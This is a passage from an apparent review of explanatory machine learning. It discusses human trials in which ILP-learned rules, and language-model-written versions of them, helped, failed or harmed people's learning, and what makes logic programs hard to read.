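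One group of 22 students first looked for the rule themselves, and only one found it. The other 21 scored 1.76 out of 7 on average. After reading the four rules that an ILP system called Metagol had learned, they scored 5.24. A second group saw the rules straight away and scored 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would have earned about 2.5 points. Many students presumably left questions unanswered before they saw the rules. The improvement is large even compared with guessing, but it only shows that people with Prolog training can apply four short rules.

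### When explanations help and when they harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found that learned rules can also make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about claiming territories on islands, and an ILP system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The researchers translated the rules from Prolog into sentences and pictures before showing them to participants.

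The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half practised with only the correct answers as feedback, and the other half also saw explanations. A "pair" means two places in a winning line with the third still free.

| Task | Learned rule | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make a move that wins | None found |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Higher scores than without them (p = 0.028) |
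| Win in three moves | Make one pair, let your opponent block it, then follow the rule for two moves | Scores fell after training (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. One is that applying a rule must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move fails this condition because it only describes what people would do anyway.

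Second, the program must be short enough to learn. They measure this by the number of possible programs of the same size:

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses, m the number of clause templates, p the number of predicates and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. For this game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2. Ai and colleagues used people's written descriptions of their strategies to estimate that the online participants could handle two clauses and a separate group of students could handle four. Two clauses allow 1,024 possible programs, and four allow about a million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, which allow 34 billion possible programs.

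The limits of two and four clauses are rough estimates. They come from the same experiments as the harm they are meant to explain, so they need testing on new people. If they are approximately right, most programs in this field are too long to teach in one short session. World2Rules, for example, learned 15 rules about runways.

The third trial found no effect on scores. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, asked people to sort fruit by weight using a balance. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. For each order, half saw explanations of merging based on learned rules. The analysis covered 79 people across these four groups.

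Learning to merge first raised people's sorting scores (p = 0.001), although this order also changed how recently they had practised sorting. The explanations made no significant difference to merging or sorting scores, but they may have changed how people sorted. Among those who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number using a method like quicksort, an efficient algorithm, rose from 7 to 13 out of 20. This evidence is weak because another method became more common in each of the other groups, and the researchers reported the most distinct change for each group.

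### Explanations written by language models

In the games and sorting trials, experts had to write templates to turn the rules into English. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether language models could do this instead. An earlier version of the paper called their system LENS. It works in five steps:

1. Hopper, an ILP system, learns five Prolog programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Each one builds on those before it.
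2. Two language models trained on code describe the programs in English.
3. A reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combines the descriptions into an explanation for people without a technical background.
4. Three models, the same two and o3-mini, score the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.
5. The researchers check the top quarter by hand and pick one explanation for each of three lessons.

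Each circuit has one broken gate, which keeps a bulb from lighting. A person can supply power at one point and see whether the bulb comes on. The best first test divides the suspect gates as evenly as possible. If p is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Participants' scores depended on how much information their chosen test gave, compared with the best test available. With eight suspects, for example, a test that divides them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and one that divides them one and seven gives 0.54 bits.

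The model judges preferred the system's explanations to the hand-written templates from the games and sorting trials (p < 0.001). But the games templates had helped people win in two moves, so the judges' preferences are doubtful evidence of what teaches people.

The human trial had 144 participants after exclusions. All of them got feedback during the lessons.

| Group | People | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
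| Self-learning | 40 | none |
| Language model | 62 | the ones chosen in step 5 |
| Expert | 42 | short ones written by the researchers |

Everyone then answered 15 questions, five each about circuits, finding a blockage in water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), so the language models' explanations did not meet Michie's standard. The experts' explanations did not meet it either for the participants as a whole.

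Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this subgroup, people given expert explanations did better on circuits than those given none, by about one standard deviation (p = 0.046), and better than those given the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). This result is only suggestive, because the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and also tried other subgroups. For lists, the benefit appeared among slow readers, but for pipes it appeared among fast readers on difficult questions.

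They attribute the failure to length and complexity. The expert explanation for the third lesson takes 38 words to say that the best test is the one whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version takes more than 300 words and introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". The judges scored explanations on depth and detail, and did not penalise those that were harder to follow than the task itself.

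Length may not be the only reason, because the explanation for the second lesson also seems to reverse a relation. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb, and gate 3 works only if it gets power from both. Someone supplies power to the cable from gate 1 to gate 3, and the bulb lights. Gates 2 and 3 must be working, so gate 1 is broken. The expert explanation correctly groups the gates whose output leads only to the test point. The language model's explanation instead groups the gates that get all their power from the test point. No gate here does, so that explanation would not rule out any of the three. The trial therefore can't show whether a long but fully correct explanation would have taught people more.

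The three judges also gave high scores of 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation that the researchers rejected as wrong. It treated every circuit as a single path and counted the gates before and after the test point.

All these language models are old by late 2026, and newer ones might avoid such errors. They could also write 40 words if asked. Before relying on their explanations, developers would still need to test them on people, because model judges' scores didn't predict what people learned.

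### What makes a program hard to read

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students with some Prolog training four programs about families. Each program defined a predicate called only `p`, and the students answered seven questions about it. Half the time, the program also contained an invented predicate `p1`, which meant "parent".

| Meaning of `p` | Clauses without `p1` | Clauses with `p1` | Average score out of 7 | Students who named `p` correctly |
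|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 | 28 |
| grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 | 50 |
| great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 | 54 |
| ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 32 |

"Ancestor" was the hardest, though it has half as many clauses as the long version of "great-grandparent". It is recursive:

```
p(A, B) :- p1(A, B).
p(A, B) :- p1(A, C), p(C, B).
```

The second clause uses `p` to define `p`, so a reader has to apply it repeatedly to see how far it reaches. In the long version of "great-grandparent", the eight clauses differ only in where they use `mother` or `father`, so a reader who understands one of them understands the rest. The students saw the programs in the order the table lists them, so practice may have helped them with the third and tiredness may have made them do worse on the last.

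The invented predicate cut "great-grandparent" from eight clauses to three, but it didn't generally help the students. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) suggests a possible reason. It found that extra lines and new concepts slow readers down much more than repeated variables do, and an invented predicate saves lines but adds a concept. Students who named `p` correctly did much better on "ancestor" than those who named it wrongly (5.75 against 3.08), though they may have found the right name because they already understood the program.

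Negation is another obstacle. Before the games trial, another ILP system had learned to win noughts and crosses in two moves with these clauses, where P, Q and R are positions on the board:

```
win_2(P, Q)     :- win_2_1_1(P, Q), \+ win_2_1_1(Q, R).
win_2_1_1(P, Q) :- move(P, Q), \+ win_1(Q, R).
```

They mean: move so that your opponent can't win at once and has no reply that stops you from winning at once. To work this out, a reader has to change sides twice and follow one "not" inside another. The participants saw explanations of a simpler program instead:

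```
win_2(P, Q) :- move(P, Q), win_2_1(Q).
win_2_1(Q)  :- number_of_pairs(Q, x, 2), number_of_pairs(Q, o, 0).
```

This version is easier to understand because the opponent seems able to block only one of the two pairs. But that isn't always true. Suppose X has just moved to reach this position:

```
X X .
O O X
. O X
```

The rule counts the move as winning because X has two pairs and O has none. But both pairs can only be completed in the top right corner, so O blocks them both by playing there, and the game is drawn. The position arises only if X has just missed an immediate win, so the error hardly matters in play. Still, most people who read the rule would probably accept it as correct.

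People can have trouble with rules that contain "not" or "and". In a small survey for *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), participants disagreed about explanations that relied on the absence of a word. One participant, who seldom made decisions that way, dismissed most such explanations as noise. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that some readers misunderstand "and" in learned rules, and that on some data people found longer rules more plausible. A reader who takes "red and short" to include every red car and every short car will think that adding a condition makes a rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer.

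### From one clause to the whole program

Here is an invented program about the trains:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), colour(C, red), \+ held(T).
held(T)      :- has_car(T, C), len(C, long), \+ cleared(T).
cleared(T)   :- has_car(T, C), colour(C, green).
```

Each clause is easy to read. A train goes east if it has a red car and isn't held, a train with a long car is held unless it is cleared, and a green car clears it. Train t2 has a short red car and a long blue one, so it is held. If someone paints the blue car green, the train is cleared and goes east. Green doesn't appear in the `eastbound` clause, so a person who reads only that clause would expect the paint to make no difference.

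Checking even a single logical statement is difficult. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 participants judged whether logical conditions correctly described what a function does. They judged poorly and were too sure of their answers, even though they could see the code. Someone checking a clause about a black box can compare it only with the box's outputs.

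People can avoid some of this difficulty by running a program instead of working out its result in their heads. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a system in which users write a short formal query about an agent's behaviour and get video clips that match it. People with no training in logic learned to write and interpret such queries, as long as the queries weren't very complex. With the train program, a user could change the colour of a car and run `?- eastbound(t2).` again. This gives a reliable answer for that train, but the user still has to think of trying green paint.

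When the program is a surrogate, its disagreements with the black box add to the reader's own mistakes. Suppose the surrogate has a fidelity of 90%, and a reader works out its answer correctly 75% of the time, about the students' score in the chemistry trial. If the answers are yes or no and the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the box correctly in

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

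of cases. If the box says yes to 80% of inputs, a person who always guessed yes would do better.

None of the ILP trials tested whether rules help people predict a black box, because their rules described a concept or a strategy and the scores didn't depend on any black box. In GloVE's user study, people did predict a black box's behaviour, but there was no group without an explanation. To test such rules against Michie's standard, a trial would need one group to study the black box's past answers and another to study the same answers with the rules, and both groups to predict what it will do next.
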